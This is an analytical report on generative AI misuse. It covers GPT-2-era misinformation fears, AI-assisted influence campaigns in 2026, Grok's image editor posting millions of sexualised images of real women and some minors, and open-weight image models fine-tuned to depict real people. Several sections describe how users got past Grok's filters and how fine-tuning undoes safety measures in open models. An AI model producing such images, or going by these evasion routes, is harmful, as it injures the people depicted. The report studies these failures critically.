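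These findings are less reassuring than they may seem. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta (2025) describe spending months trying to build a full database of political uses of AI and ending up with 71 examples. Campaign consultants submitted very few. Meta and Google label some political advertisements as digitally created, but researchers can't search for the label, so their assistants had to look through the advertisements one by one. Three other databases each had fewer than 100 examples. Brennen and colleagues think the worst predictions were wrong, but that nobody has enough data to call political misinformation "not an AI problem", as Kapoor and Narayanan did.

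The databases are also poorly suited to recording the kind of misuse feared from GPT-2. A striking fake video attracts journalists, but a thousand machine-written comments may go unnoticed because they look like the opinions of a thousand people. A cost of a few hundred dollars per fake matters mainly to someone who wants hundreds, each for a different audience.

Another difficulty is that the warnings may have helped prevent the harm. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) reports that influencers and political consultants made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote candidates rather than attack them, to limit legal and reputational risks. If so, the technology was good enough to deceive, and the restraint could disappear if the penalties did. In April 2026, The American Prospect described American politics as inundated with deepfakes. Most state laws on the subject require only disclosure.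 Kreps, who had tested GPT-2 for OpenAI seven years earlier, told the magazine that legislators were likely to be "addressing yesterday's problems".

### Influence campaigns in 2026

Companies that host models can see some of what the public databases miss. OpenAI rates the influence campaigns it finds for impact on a scale from 1 to 6, and few had scored above 2. In October 2026, it described a Russian campaign rated 5 and an Iranian one rated 4 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. These were the first it had considered high-impact, according to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*.

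The Russian operators ran a supposed research centre in Latin America under an invented leader and employed local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. In one recording, released during protests in Bolivia, a supposed employee of the state water company claimed the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government had to deny it publicly.

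The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and used ChatGPT to polish their articles and write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets published or republished nearly 100 of the articles. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers, as Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*. The operators also generated social media comments in English and Persian, which got few likes or replies.

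OpenAI's 2019 list described these activities well, including their misleading articles, false identities and automated posts, but it was less accurate about what would make them effective. The mass-produced comments, the closest match to the feared flood of synthetic text, did worst. The campaigns worked when they got a story into a real publication or had real people do the research, and those people produced much of the Russian centre's output themselves. OpenAI remarked that the campaigns closely resembled complex operations from before AI, with some of the work made easier.

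A company's misuse reports cover only its own customers, and the company chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which devotes about 40 pages to influence operations, warns that its cases are the most notable, not typical. Nobody has comparable records for open-weight models.

### Did the early alarm make later ones easier to dismiss?

Some people regard GPT-2 as a false alarm that taught developers and the public to ignore later warnings. There is some evidence that people cite it as a reason to doubt such warnings. Kapoor and Narayanan list GPT-2 first among AI releases that caused fears of mass misinformation, followed by Meta's LLaMA model in 2023 and smartphone image editors in 2024. They give the fact that these fears did not come true as a reason to doubt the next one.

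There is much less evidence that this changed what developers did. In 2019 the immediate effect was the opposite, as several other groups copied OpenAI's caution. Stability AI also began with a brief staged release, and the main reason it later gave Congress for publishing its models was wider access, not that earlier warnings had proved wrong. Polling in 2024 suggests the public was still worried. OpenAI had also presented GPT-2's risk as uncertain, so the absence of misuse does not show that its caution was a mistake.

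The alarm more plausibly did harm by directing attention to the wrong misuse. *Don't Panic Yet*, a review of the evidence on AI and elections, argues that concentrating on election misuse can distract people from other harms. The Deeptrace study had noted a similar imbalance in 2019. Kapoor and Narayanan limit their scepticism to political misinformation and list non-consensual images and CSAM among the real dangers of generative models, so their argument is not a reason to ignore warnings about sexual images.

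## Why did Grok's image editor launch open to a misuse known since 2017?

Grok is a hosted model, so xAI could refuse any request and change the rules for every user at once. By 2025, using AI to undress women in photographs was a notorious misuse, and OpenAI and Google had safeguards against it in competing products. Yet in nine days around New Year 2026, Grok posted more than a million sexualised images of women on X, many made from ordinary people's photographs.

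Much of the public evidence about the decisions behind the editor comes from the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada. The office questioned xAI and its sister company X Corp., which operates X, and published its findings in June 2026.

### How the editor reached a public feed

xAI gave Grok an image generator in August 2024, using another company's model, and that December switched to its own model, Aurora. At that stage, other people could see a picture only if the user shared it. In March 2025 xAI let people generate images through @Grok, the chatbot's public account on X, and about a month later it let them edit photographs there too. Anyone could now reply to a stranger's picture with an instruction, and the altered version would appear in the same thread, in front of the person it showed.

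In July 2025 xAI replaced Aurora with Grok Imagine, which better preserved the face in the original photograph. An editor like this can depict a private individual from one picture and a one-sentence instruction, without any fine-tuning.

On 23 and 24 December 2025, xAI added an "Edit Image" button to pictures on X, including those that other people had posted. The button took users to Grok's website, where they could alter the picture and download it or post it on X.

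### Warnings about this product

People were using the public account to undress women in photos within weeks of getting the editing feature. Citizen Digital's *Kenyans on X raise alarm after users use Grok AI chatbot* covered the practice in Kenya. Maiberg (2025) brought it to wider attention on 6 May 2025 with *Elon Musk's Grok AI Will 'Remove Her Clothes' In Public, On X*, crediting Kolina Koltai of the investigative group Bellingcat. Grok refused to produce full nudity but would put the woman in a bikini or lingerie. Maiberg considered this particularly bad because Grok was so easy to use and often posted the result beneath the woman's own photograph, even though other apps made more explicit images.

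X did not comment. Newcombe's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is as Gross as You Might Expect* quotes a reply that Grok generated when an activist asked it for an explanation, which mentioned "a gap in our safeguards" and a policy review. A chatbot can generate such a reply whether or not the company is reviewing its policies. However, Digital Camera World's *Remove her clothes* reported that Grok began refusing these requests after Maiberg's article. xAI had presumably intervened, which would mean it could block such requests seven months before it added the button.

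It is unclear why the refusals did not last. They may have covered only certain wordings, or xAI may not have carried them over when it changed models in July.

A second warning came in August, after xAI added a "Spicy" setting that turned generated pictures into videos with nudity. Fifteen American consumer and child-safety groups asked state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission to investigate. Their letter, the Consumer Federation of America's *Urgent request for investigation into xAI's "Grok Imagine"* (2025), cites a journalist at The Verge who got topless videos of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity. It contrasts Grok with Google's and OpenAI's video generators, which had safeguards against this. The age check was nominal, since the phone app asked for a year of birth with 2000 already selected.

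xAI did not offer the Spicy setting for real photographs that users uploaded. The groups warned that the company could remove this limit at any moment and that doing so "would unleash a torrent of obviously nonconsensual deepfakes". They were right about the torrent but not quite about its source, which was mainly still pictures from the public account. Tyler Johnston, whose organisation signed the letter, told Reuters' *Elon Musk's Grok AI floods X with sexualized photos of women* (2026) that the groups had described "a nudification tool waiting to be weaponized".

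The misuse was therefore foreseeable by all three tests before the December launch. The warnings were public, they identified both the targets (women whose photographs were on X) and the feature people would use, and competitors already had working safeguards. The Deeptrace study came out 6.3 years before the launch. If the editing feature of spring 2025 had already made the misuse easy, the lead time was about 5.6 years.

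### The surge

The spring feature was arguably a more important release than the button. The Canadian investigators found that the abuse happened mainly through the @Grok account, which had been able to edit photographs for eight months. The button made editing more visible, but the timing suggests that publicity mattered at least as much. On 24 December, according to Human Rights Watch's *The Human Cost of Unregulated AI Tools*, Elon Musk encouraged people to try the new feature. On 31 December he posted pictures Grok had made of him in a bikini and of a rocket with a woman's undressed body on top.

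*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times investigation, used data from an analytics company to count the pictures @Grok posted. The account posted 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December, about fourteen times as many. Requests to undress people had been rising throughout December, so Musk's posts did not start the trend, but they coincided with its fastest growth.

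The public setting also let people use the editor to harass others. A musician in Rio de Janeiro told Reuters that she had posted a photo of herself with her cat on New Year's Eve, and that pictures of her nearly naked were soon circulating. When she protested on X, more people asked Grok for even more explicit versions. At the time, Musk was posting laughing emojis in response to edited pictures of famous people in bikinis.

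### How many images?

Several groups estimated the scale of the misuse, but each counted something slightly different. The best-known figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit that campaigns against online abuse.

| Who counted | Period | What they examined | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Random sample of 20,000 images | Sexualised images of anyone | 65%, or about 3 million |
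| Conger and colleagues | 31 December to 8 January | 525,000 images from 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million |
| Genevieve Oh, a deepfake researcher | 24 hours from 5 to 6 January | Images @Grok posted | Sexually suggestive or undressed images | About 6,700 an hour |
| AI Forensics, a European non-profit | 25 December to 1 January | 20,000 images, collected without filtering by content | People in minimal attire, such as underwear or bikinis | 53% |

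The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center found 12,995 of 20,000 sampled images, or 65%, to be sexualised and applied that share to an estimated total of 4.6 million, which gives about three million. The sampling error is less than one percentage point, so the definition of "sexualised" matters much more. It covers anyone in a sexual position, in revealing clothing such as swimwear, or coated in a fluid meant to look sexual, so it includes images of invented people and of users who asked for pictures of themselves. The three million is therefore not a count of non-consensual images, let alone of victims.

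The Center also found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample and estimated that there were more than 23,000 in total. This estimate is less precise because it is based on few images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, which doesn't account for any mistakes in judging age.

Musk sued the Center in 2023 over an earlier study of X, and although a court dismissed the case, readers might question the Center's impartiality. A separate analysis by Conger and colleagues helps address that doubt. They used one AI model to find women and another to find sexual content, checked some of the results by hand, and counted only women, so their lower estimate makes sense.

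Oh's count of 6,700 sexualised images an hour is harder to reconcile with the other estimates, which average about 11,400 an hour (the Center) and 8,300 (Conger and colleagues). Oh may have captured only some of the posts or chosen a quieter day. Even her lower figure far exceeds the average of 79 new images an hour across the other five leading sites for such images, according to The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

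In *Grok Unleashed*, a study by AI Forensics, Bouchaud (2026) used a Google model to classify the images and confirmed the main proportions by hand on 100 of them. Only 6% of the images showed recognisable public figures, so most of the people depicted were probably ordinary users or minor influencers. About 2% appeared to show someone aged 18 or under. Most of these people were not in minimal attire, but a manual check found 30 images of girls or young women who were.

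### A risk that xAI rated as low

A privacy impact assessment describes how a product will use personal information, what could go wrong, and what the organisation will do about it. X Corp. wrote one for Aurora but did not update it to cover Grok Imagine until March 2026, eight months after the new model launched and two months after the surge. The updated assessment mentions an incident response protocol without explaining what it involves. It cites the events of December as evidence that the protocol works, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada disagreed.

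xAI assessed Grok in general but not the @Grok account. It told the investigators that the account needed no separate assessment because it processed no new data and only combined two existing services, generating a reply and posting it. That may be correct about the data, but it misses the main difference for the person in the picture. A degrading image on a user's own screen can do harm later if the user shares it, while @Grok published it immediately.

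xAI's assessment did recognise the misuse. It acknowledged that people could use the technology to make photorealistic images for sexual exploitation or blackmail. This is unusually direct evidence that a developer had foreseen the harm. Besides its existing safeguards, xAI proposed to limit how many requests people could make without logging in. Most abuse would then come from an account that the company could identify and close. It considered the periodic generation of sexualised deepfakes a "low" risk.

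This plan suits a small number of offenders who want to stay hidden, not thousands of people making requests openly from their own accounts, and closing an account does nothing about a picture that is already public. The Commissioner's office found that xAI had not considered that many users might do this at once. According to Newcombe, only dozens of people seemed to be making such requests in May 2025, so a forecast of occasional abuse may have matched what the company had seen. But xAI then made two changes that were each a reason to assess the risk again. It improved the model, and it put an editing button on pictures across a network with more than 500 million users, according to AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026).

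xAI had also made a commitment to look for this risk. AI Forensics notes that it had signed the safety chapter of the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose list of risks to identify includes CSAM and NCII.

The evidence about xAI's safety staff is much thinner. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI in Crisis as More People Speak Out* mentions critics who blamed "internal upheaval" as well as weak safeguards. *Grok створює сексуалізовані діпфейки попри обіцянки xAI*, published by the Ukrainian site InternetUA in June 2026, reports second-hand that an engineer lost their job after repeatedly raising concerns about AI safety and Grok's risks. If true, this would suggest a dispute over restrictions, but it doesn't establish why the engineer was dismissed or whether managers rejected a proposed safeguard before the December launch. The privacy assessments are better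 evidence because they record what the companies considered and what they left out.

### The companies' defence

xAI and X Corp. told the Canadian investigators that they had never intended Grok to make sexualised deepfakes of real people. xAI's rules already prohibited sexualising children and depicting anyone's likeness "in a pornographic manner". It also had filters on prompts and outputs, content moderation, and lists of hashes for recognising known CSAM.

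These safeguards were poorly suited to this misuse. A hash list can't recognise a new image that Grok has made from a family photograph. The investigators' example of a filter, a classifier that looks for key words such as "child", would not protect an adult. A rule against pornography may not cover a picture of a colleague in a tiny bikini.

The companies attributed the surge to "adversarial users" who deliberately used innocent-sounding words to get round the safeguards. But AI Forensics reported that simple, direct requests were enough, and Maiberg had described the same thing in May. Both accounts may be partly true, since Grok did refuse full nudity and some users probably used euphemisms to get as close to it as they could, but evasion can't explain why direct requests worked. Reuters counted 102 requests to put people in bikinis during ten minutes on 2 January and found that Grok had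 fully complied with at least 21 and partly with seven more. A filter may have stopped some of the others, or Grok may not have answered them.

The companies mainly argued that "users bear primary responsibility" for what they generate. They said that the user decides how a person's photograph will be used, and that the purpose is personal or artistic, which would put it outside Canada's commercial privacy law. Musk had similarly promised on 3 January that people who made illegal content with Grok would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. *xAI sues Grok user for generating nonconsensual sexualized deepfakes* (Moon, 2026) reports that in July 2026 xAI sued a man who had used Grok to sexualise images of adults and children.

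The users share the blame, and the law can punish them, but the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada pointed out that the companies had collected the photographs, built and hosted the editor, and offered it as part of their business. Relying on punishment also requires a company to act on complaints. A 23-year-old student told The Star she had reported edited pictures of herself to X and received no reply. When she reported another post by one of the users responsible, X told her the post had broken no rules. X Corp. said it had suspended repeat and serious offenders and reported some to the police.

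The companies had no process for checking that people in the pictures had consented, and said that obtaining consent was not their job. The Commissioner's office accepted that checking might be impractical on a general social network, and that the companies had a legitimate interest in offering an image editor. But an image editor can refuse to sexualise photographs of real people without checking consent. When journalists asked ChatGPT for such edits in January, it refused to alter the people's clothing in that way.

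### Did the restrictions work?

xAI and X Corp. say they began investigating on 28 December. A widely quoted apology appeared on the @Grok account the same day, but Ars Technica's *xAI silent after Grok sexualized images of kids* (2026) reported that Grok had generated it at a user's request and that xAI itself had said nothing.

The companies searched for offending posts and refined their classifiers. On 8 January, xAI blocked @Grok from making sexualised deepfakes of identifiable people and restricted the account's image features to paying subscribers. On 14 January, it extended the block to Grok's app, its website and the version built into X. According to DW, X also said it would stop users from generating pictures of real people in bikinis or underwear where this was illegal. The first technical restrictions took more than ten days, which the Commissioner's office considered too long.

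X may have required a subscription because a payment makes a user easier to trace. Human Rights Watch objected that X had limited the feature to paying customers instead of disabling it. AI Forensics found that verified users had made 22% of the images before the change, so many people willing to misuse the editor may have been subscribers.

The restrictions cut the share of the public @Grok account's images that showed people in minimal attire from 53% in late December to below 10% by 13 and 14 January. X Corp. told the investigators that "unwanted sexual content violations" had fallen by about half, a smaller drop, but did not say how many there had been. Conger and colleagues found that Grok largely ignored requests for bikinis but would still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits, which accounted for some of the remaining images.

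Away from the public feed, the restrictions were much weaker. Nine Reuters reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another, told Grok that the people shown had not consented, and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions. The Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images* gives their results:

| Dates in January 2026 | Requests | Sexualised images produced | Share |
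|---|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 | 55 | 45 | 82% |
| 27 to 28 | 43 | 29 | 67% |

The difference between the two rounds is small enough to be due to chance. The later round is more damaging because it took place two weeks after xAI said it had extended the block to all versions of Grok. In the first round, Grok produced 17 of the images after the reporters told it they would use the pictures to degrade the person. ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama refused every identical or nearly identical request. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so the test did not measure how well Grok blocked those.

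According to Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men*, a reporter at The Verge found that Grok removed the clothes from his own photographs for free, and that its website did not require an account.

By June 2026 the companies had added more safeguards. They told the Canadian investigators that Grok was better at recognising requests to remove or alter clothing and at detecting images of minors. They also said that they monitored its use in real time and searched social media for violations, and that xAI was testing a system that would consider the context of a request. They had also stopped non-paying users from generating images in the Imagine section of Grok's app and website.

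In June 2026, WIRED found dozens of sexualised images and videos of famous women on Grok's website, some of them photorealistic, InternetUA reported. Some disappeared after WIRED asked about them. Users had reportedly turned to veiled descriptions, so the companies' claim that people were evading safeguards fits that month better than the previous December. Competitors were not perfect either. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that Gemini rejected one test request but eventually produced a picture of a celebrity trapped in a giant's hand.

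WIRED's examples show that harmful images still got through, but not how often. The companies did not give the Canadian investigators convincing figures either. xAI said it had no reliable way to count the harmful deepfakes made with its app and website, and X Corp. reported only that it had removed 126 posts after complaints from Canada. The Commissioner's office recommended suspending Grok Imagine until the companies could show that the safeguards worked. The companies refused, saying they were already taking all reasonable steps, and the office left the case unresolved. Litigation also continued, and *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Oregon and Virginia sued xAI's parent company, SpaceX, in November.

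The companies agreed to send Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Philippe Dufresne, quarterly reports with statistics and to commission an independent audit every year. In *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on investigation into Grok chatbot* (2026), Dufresne welcomed these commitments but said the protections should have been in place before anyone was harmed.

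## How did open release make safeguards easier to leave out?

xAI acted slowly in January 2026, but it could still change Grok for every user at once. A developer that has published a model's weights can't do this. It has to build its safeguards into the model or the training data before release, knowing that some users will remove them. After that, other people do most of the work of turning the model into a tool for abuse, usually where the developer can't see them.

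### From the developer to the app

Kamachee and colleagues describe a process that begins when a developer uploads a general-purpose model to a model-sharing site. Other people download it, fine-tune it for a narrower purpose and upload the result, which someone else may download and alter again. A business then builds a website or phone app around one of these versions. Its customers don't need to know anything about models because they only have to upload a photograph. The images spread through private messages, social media and sites that specialise in them.

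Few organisations train capable image models or run large model-sharing sites, but many people alter the models or use the apps, so decisions made at the start of this chain affect everyone further along. Yet everyone involved can blame someone else. The developer made a general tool, the person who altered it may never have seen the victim's photograph, and the site only stored a file. The law doesn't always settle who is responsible. Ding and colleagues note that several American states have criminalised creating AI-generated intimate images without clearly defining who counts as the creator.

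The developer can't recall published weights and, as Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues point out in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), doesn't normally learn how people use them. Someone may run the model on a home computer or on rented computing power. Companies that specialise in hosting models know which model a customer is using, so a developer could ask them to watch for abuse, but this wouldn't cover people who run the model at home.

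Altered versions of an openly released model are just as hard to recall as the original. After Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, users saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. According to Kamachee and colleagues, some stayed there for almost five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

### From celebrities to anyone

When Stable Diffusion came out, people who misused it for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) mostly made pictures of celebrities. The model had learned what many famous people looked like because the web is full of captioned photographs of them, but it could not draw private people who weren't named in its training data. In September 2022, a month after the launch, a fine-tuning technique became available that needed only three to five photographs of someone. The model learns to associate a new label with the person's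 face, which it can then combine with anything else it can draw. A few pictures from a family album or a social media account were now enough to make NCII of a private person.

Another technique, low-rank adaptation, reduced the computing resources needed for fine-tuning and made the results easier to share. A model stores its weights in large grids of numbers. Low-rank adaptation leaves each grid *W* unchanged and trains two much thinner grids, *B* and *A*, whose product is added to *W*, so the adapted model uses *W* + *BA*. If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it holds a million numbers. A 1,000-by-10 *B* and a 10-by-1,000 *A* hold 20,000 between them, so there are 2% as many numbers to train and store. People can share the correction *BA* as a small add-on file with anyone who already has the original model.

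*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) measured how common models of real people had become by the end of 2024. Civitai hosted 34,439 models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", which users had downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four-fifths of these models were low-rank add-ons. The researchers also hand-labelled 15,349 altered versions of Stable Diffusion and of Flux, a newer open-weight image generator, on Civitai and Hugging Face. Of these, 2,083 were designed to depict an identifiable person, and 96% of those depicted a woman. The researchers found no sign that any of these people had consented.

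Not everyone depicted in the "Celebrity" models was famous. Creators had labelled more than 1,000 of these models as showing someone known from Instagram, and one of the people depicted had fewer than 10,000 followers. The study probably missed most private victims, because someone who makes a model of a classmate has no reason to tag it "Celebrity", or to publish it at all. It therefore shows that the risk had spread beyond public figures but doesn't measure how far it had spread.

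The study also can't show how many of the models people used for sexual images. Creators tagged 14.5% of the Civitai models "sexy" and well under 1% "nude" or similarly explicit terms, but they had good reason to avoid such tags because Civitai prohibited suggestive pictures of real people. Hawkins and colleagues did not test the models because testing would have meant making more non-consensual images. Download counts don't measure how many images people made, since one person may make thousands with a model and another none. Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of the open developers, but the counts come from the sites' public records.

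The sites' rules restricted less than they appeared to. Civitai's restrictions applied mainly to pictures on the site, so a creator could publish a model of a real person as long as the sample images were innocuous. Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it depicted, but still hosted almost 200 of the models the researchers identified. Civitai was stricter about children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models intended for CSAM, and the researchers found no models there designed to depict children realistically, which suggests that a site could enforce a rule when it tried.

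Most creators can't have uploaded these models for money from Civitai. The 34,439 models had earned about $1,500 in tips in total, or roughly four cents each. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had published only one such model, and one had published 975.

### What deepfake developers felt responsible for

*Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with eleven men, including developers, moderators and users, involved in a project that made free software for face-swapped videos. The study came out two months before Stable Diffusion, so it concerns an older kind of tool. The researchers chose this project because it had publicly condemned non-consensual pornography, and its members had probably thought about misuse more than most.

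The software's licence let anyone use it for any purpose, a right that free-software advocates call "Freedom 0", and required altered versions to carry the same terms. The project's leaders spoke as if the licence left them no choice, and one said of misuse that "we can't do anything about that". He did not mention that he had helped choose the licence. Changing it would have required the agreement of many anonymous contributors, and a moderator thought that giving up open-source status would "kill the project" by driving away volunteers.

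The leaders had considered adding a watermark or a filter to block pornographic images, but many participants saw no point because anyone could delete such features from the code. One leader expected a filter to make things worse, because people would switch to an unfiltered copy and leave the forums where moderators enforced the project's rules. Another participant disagreed and said restrictions would stop "a lot of people". This participant argued that people who wanted to make abusive pornography cared about the result, not how the software worked, and that only very good programmers could remove the restrictions.

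Several participants also believed that the technology would spread no matter what they did. They thought that if their project closed, users would turn to a competitor, and if one contributor left, someone else would do the work. This may be true of each contributor, but all of them can use it as an excuse. Others compared the software to paint, arguing that nobody blames the paint manufacturer for an offensive picture.

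The developers' distance from their users made it easier to think this way. One leader sometimes learned of pornographic uses from the software's crash reports. He told the interviewer that he tried not to read those details, because he needed the reports to improve the software. He accepted that someone could argue he should ban those users.

The project's moderators did refuse technical help to people making pornographic deepfakes, and they banned those who asked for it. Some participants cared about consent, but the leaders adopted public rules partly to repair the project's reputation. Google had dropped the project from its search results, and GitHub, the site that hosted its code, had put it behind a login page.

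Widder and colleagues distinguish harm caused by faulty code from harm caused by how people use the software. Open-source communities are good at dealing with faulty code, since anyone can inspect it and report a fault. They have no equivalent way to deal with harmful use, because the software may be working as intended and nobody can see what users are doing with it.

In interviews with 19 people who publish models on sharing sites, *Policy or Community?* (2026) similarly found that their sense of responsibility depended more on what their community considered acceptable than on the sites' formal policies. The interviewees used the sites' responsible-AI tools mainly to protect themselves and become better known.

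These studies are better evidence about hobbyists than about companies. Stability AI made similar arguments about access, but it had not inherited a licence from anonymous volunteers. A company that trains a model can choose the data, the terms and the release date, so it has much less reason to feel constrained.

### The same pattern in video

In October 2025, Kamachee and colleagues selected ten families of open-weight video generators, each downloaded more than 10,000 times from Hugging Face in the previous month. Only two of the ten developers had disclosed filtering sexual content from the training data, and none had disclosed a staged release. Only two reported testing for sexual content. Nvidia's technical report on its Cosmos model described attempts to make it produce sexual content and CSAM, while CogVideoX's developers said in an email that they had tested their model but did not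 say how.

None of them reported testing a model after fine-tuning it on harmful material. Safety tests usually check how a model responds to prompts, which is reasonable for a hosted model because its users can do little besides prompt it. But much of the abuse of open-weight models involves altered versions, and a model that responds harmlessly to every prompt at launch may respond very differently after an hour of further training.

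The developers may have taken precautions without disclosing them, and only the CogVideoX team replied to questions. Developers also have little incentive to describe their precautions, since publishing details exposes a company to criticism that silent competitors avoid.

Kamachee and colleagues also searched for the models' names in three sexual forums and three general ones on Reddit. The table lists six of the models, with each one's share of the search results and what its developer disclosed.

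| Model | Share in sexual forums | Share in general forums | Measures disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Video Diffusion | 46% | 24% | Licence prohibiting NCII |
| Wan | 40% | 16% | One sentence on data filtering |
| HunyuanVideo | 6% | 9% | Licence prohibiting NCII |
| CogVideoX | 0.6% | 8% | Data filtering and testing, by email |
| Mochi 1 | 0.2% | 4% | None |
| Cosmos | 0.1% | 6% | Testing for sexual content, and a licence prohibiting NCII |

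Stable Video Diffusion and Wan were clearly over-represented in the sexual forums, but developers' disclosures are a poor guide to which models people used for sexual content. Wan's filtering evidently did not prevent sexual use. Mochi 1 hardly appeared in those forums, even though its developer disclosed nothing. The developer may have taken precautions without disclosing them, or people may have preferred other models for unrelated reasons. The counts also cover all sexual content, consensual or not.

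The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes CSAM, discovered about 265 times as many realistic AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025 as in 2024. The large multiple implies that it found very few in 2024, and the figure does not show which models people used. Still, the increase came as video generators became realistic and easy to run, much as NCII increased after Stable Diffusion was released.

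### Is the capability already out?

Developers of open models can argue that abusers already have what they need, which Kamachee and colleagues call the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. If an older model without safeguards is available for free, adding safeguards to a new one may seem only to make it less useful.

The best evidence on this question comes from critics of the technology. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes small face-swapping and undressing models that independent developers have published since 2017. Nearly 200 consumer programs rely on them. Safeguards designed for large companies' models don't affect these programs, many of which were made for abuse. A filter on written prompts, for instance, is useless when the customer supplies only a photograph. The results often look fake, and some are even labeled as fake. The people shown would have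 suffered this abuse even if Stability AI had never released a model.

Kamachee and colleagues reply that a safeguard can reduce harm without making it impossible, and they compare NCII with digital piracy. One study concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results increased legal sales by 11% to 14%, even though determined people could still find the pirated copies. Kamachee and colleagues expect small obstacles to matter most for the unskilled teenagers mentioned earlier. In a survey cited by Hawkins and colleagues, 15% of American high-school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school. The survey measured awareness, and many students may have heard about the same incident, but the result still suggests that the abuse is common among teenagers.

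The piracy comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while NCII has no legal equivalent. It is also unclear how much a safeguard in an open model would hinder teenagers. Someone with few technical skills will probably use an app rather than the model itself, so the extra work falls on the app's maker, who has to fine-tune the model only once for all customers. Filtering the training data may therefore protect people mainly by making such apps worse, more expensive or less common. Restrictions by app stores, search engines and payment companies affect teenagers more directly.

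Flux is evidence that a new model can make a difference even when similar models are already available, which also weakens the argument that the capability is already out. Stable Diffusion had been available for two years when Flux came out in August 2024, yet uploads of "Celebrity" models to Civitai rose sharply that month. Hawkins and colleagues found that 35% of the Flux add-ons they examined on the site depicted real people, rising to 44% among those uploaded in December. They can't prove that Flux caused the rise in uploads, but people evidently saw some advantage in a better model, since they could have kept using the old one.

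### How much harm does a release add?

A more precise question is how much harm a release adds to what people could already do, which is its marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues propose six steps for estimating this risk and apply them to NCII.

| Step | Assessment for NCII |
|---|---|
| Identify the threat | Individuals and groups make sexual images of people they know and of public figures |
| Existing risk without open models | Photo-editing and face-swapping software already made this possible, and one automated service had produced over 100,000 such images by 2020 |
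| Existing defences | Social media companies can remove images and share lists of known ones, but the software is already widespread |
| Evidence of added risk | Users can fine-tune open models to depict a particular person, non-experts can then use the results easily, and there are several documented cases of harm |
| Ease of defending against it | Preventing the spread of general models is not feasible, because they run on ordinary laptops and phones, but sites can remove versions made for abuse |
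| Uncertainty and assumptions | People will go on misusing models already released, even if later ones have good safeguards |

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" concluded in February 2024 that open models posed "considerable marginal risk" for non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII). It considered the added risk low when people use AI to search for weaknesses in software, because automated tools for this already existed and also help defenders. The conclusion about NCII is more persuasive because the paper is generally favourable to openness, and several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

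The conclusion applies to open image models as a group, so a developer could still say that its own model adds little risk. How much risk a model adds depends largely on what it is compared with, as it did with GPT-2. A new open model may add little risk compared with the previous one, but much more compared with a hosted model that blocks sexual images of real people. Comparing an unfiltered open model with a filtered one separates the decision to publish the weights from the decision to train on pornography, which the defence of openness tends to treat as a single decision.

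Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't determine whether a model should be released. It covers only risks that someone has already thought of and doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits.

### What openness offers

Open release has substantial benefits. Only the developer of a hosted model decides what it may produce, while open weights let other people make different choices, including about lawful and consensual sexual material. Scientists can repeat an experiment on an open model years later, but a company may withdraw a hosted one. They can also study behaviour that a hosted model's filters would suppress. Small companies can build on a model they could not afford to train. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that the computing for Meta's Llama 2 text models would have cost about $6 million at 2024 prices.

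Researchers who want to find the source of a bias usually need the training data as well as the weights, and many developers of open models keep that data private. Where the data is public, outsiders can find problems that the developer missed. Thiel was able to search LAION-5B for CSAM because LAION had published it, whereas OpenAI has never let outsiders search DALL-E 2's training data in the same way.

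Most of these benefits would survive if developers took more care before release. A developer can filter the data, test the model after fine-tuning, let a small group try it first, and still publish the weights. But filtering makes a model less useful to adults who want lawful sexual content, and Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that a staged release may burden academics and small companies. A developer is also less likely to accept these drawbacks if it expects users to undo its work within days.

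### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Some researchers are therefore trying to build open models that resist harmful fine-tuning. An older technique, concept erasure, adjusts a finished model so that it no longer draws a particular thing. In *GIFT*, Abdalla, Shaheen and colleagues (2025) tested how long this lasts. They took a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Van Gogh's style erased and fine-tuned it on 20 pictures in that style. The style returned within 100 training steps, each a small adjustment of the weights.

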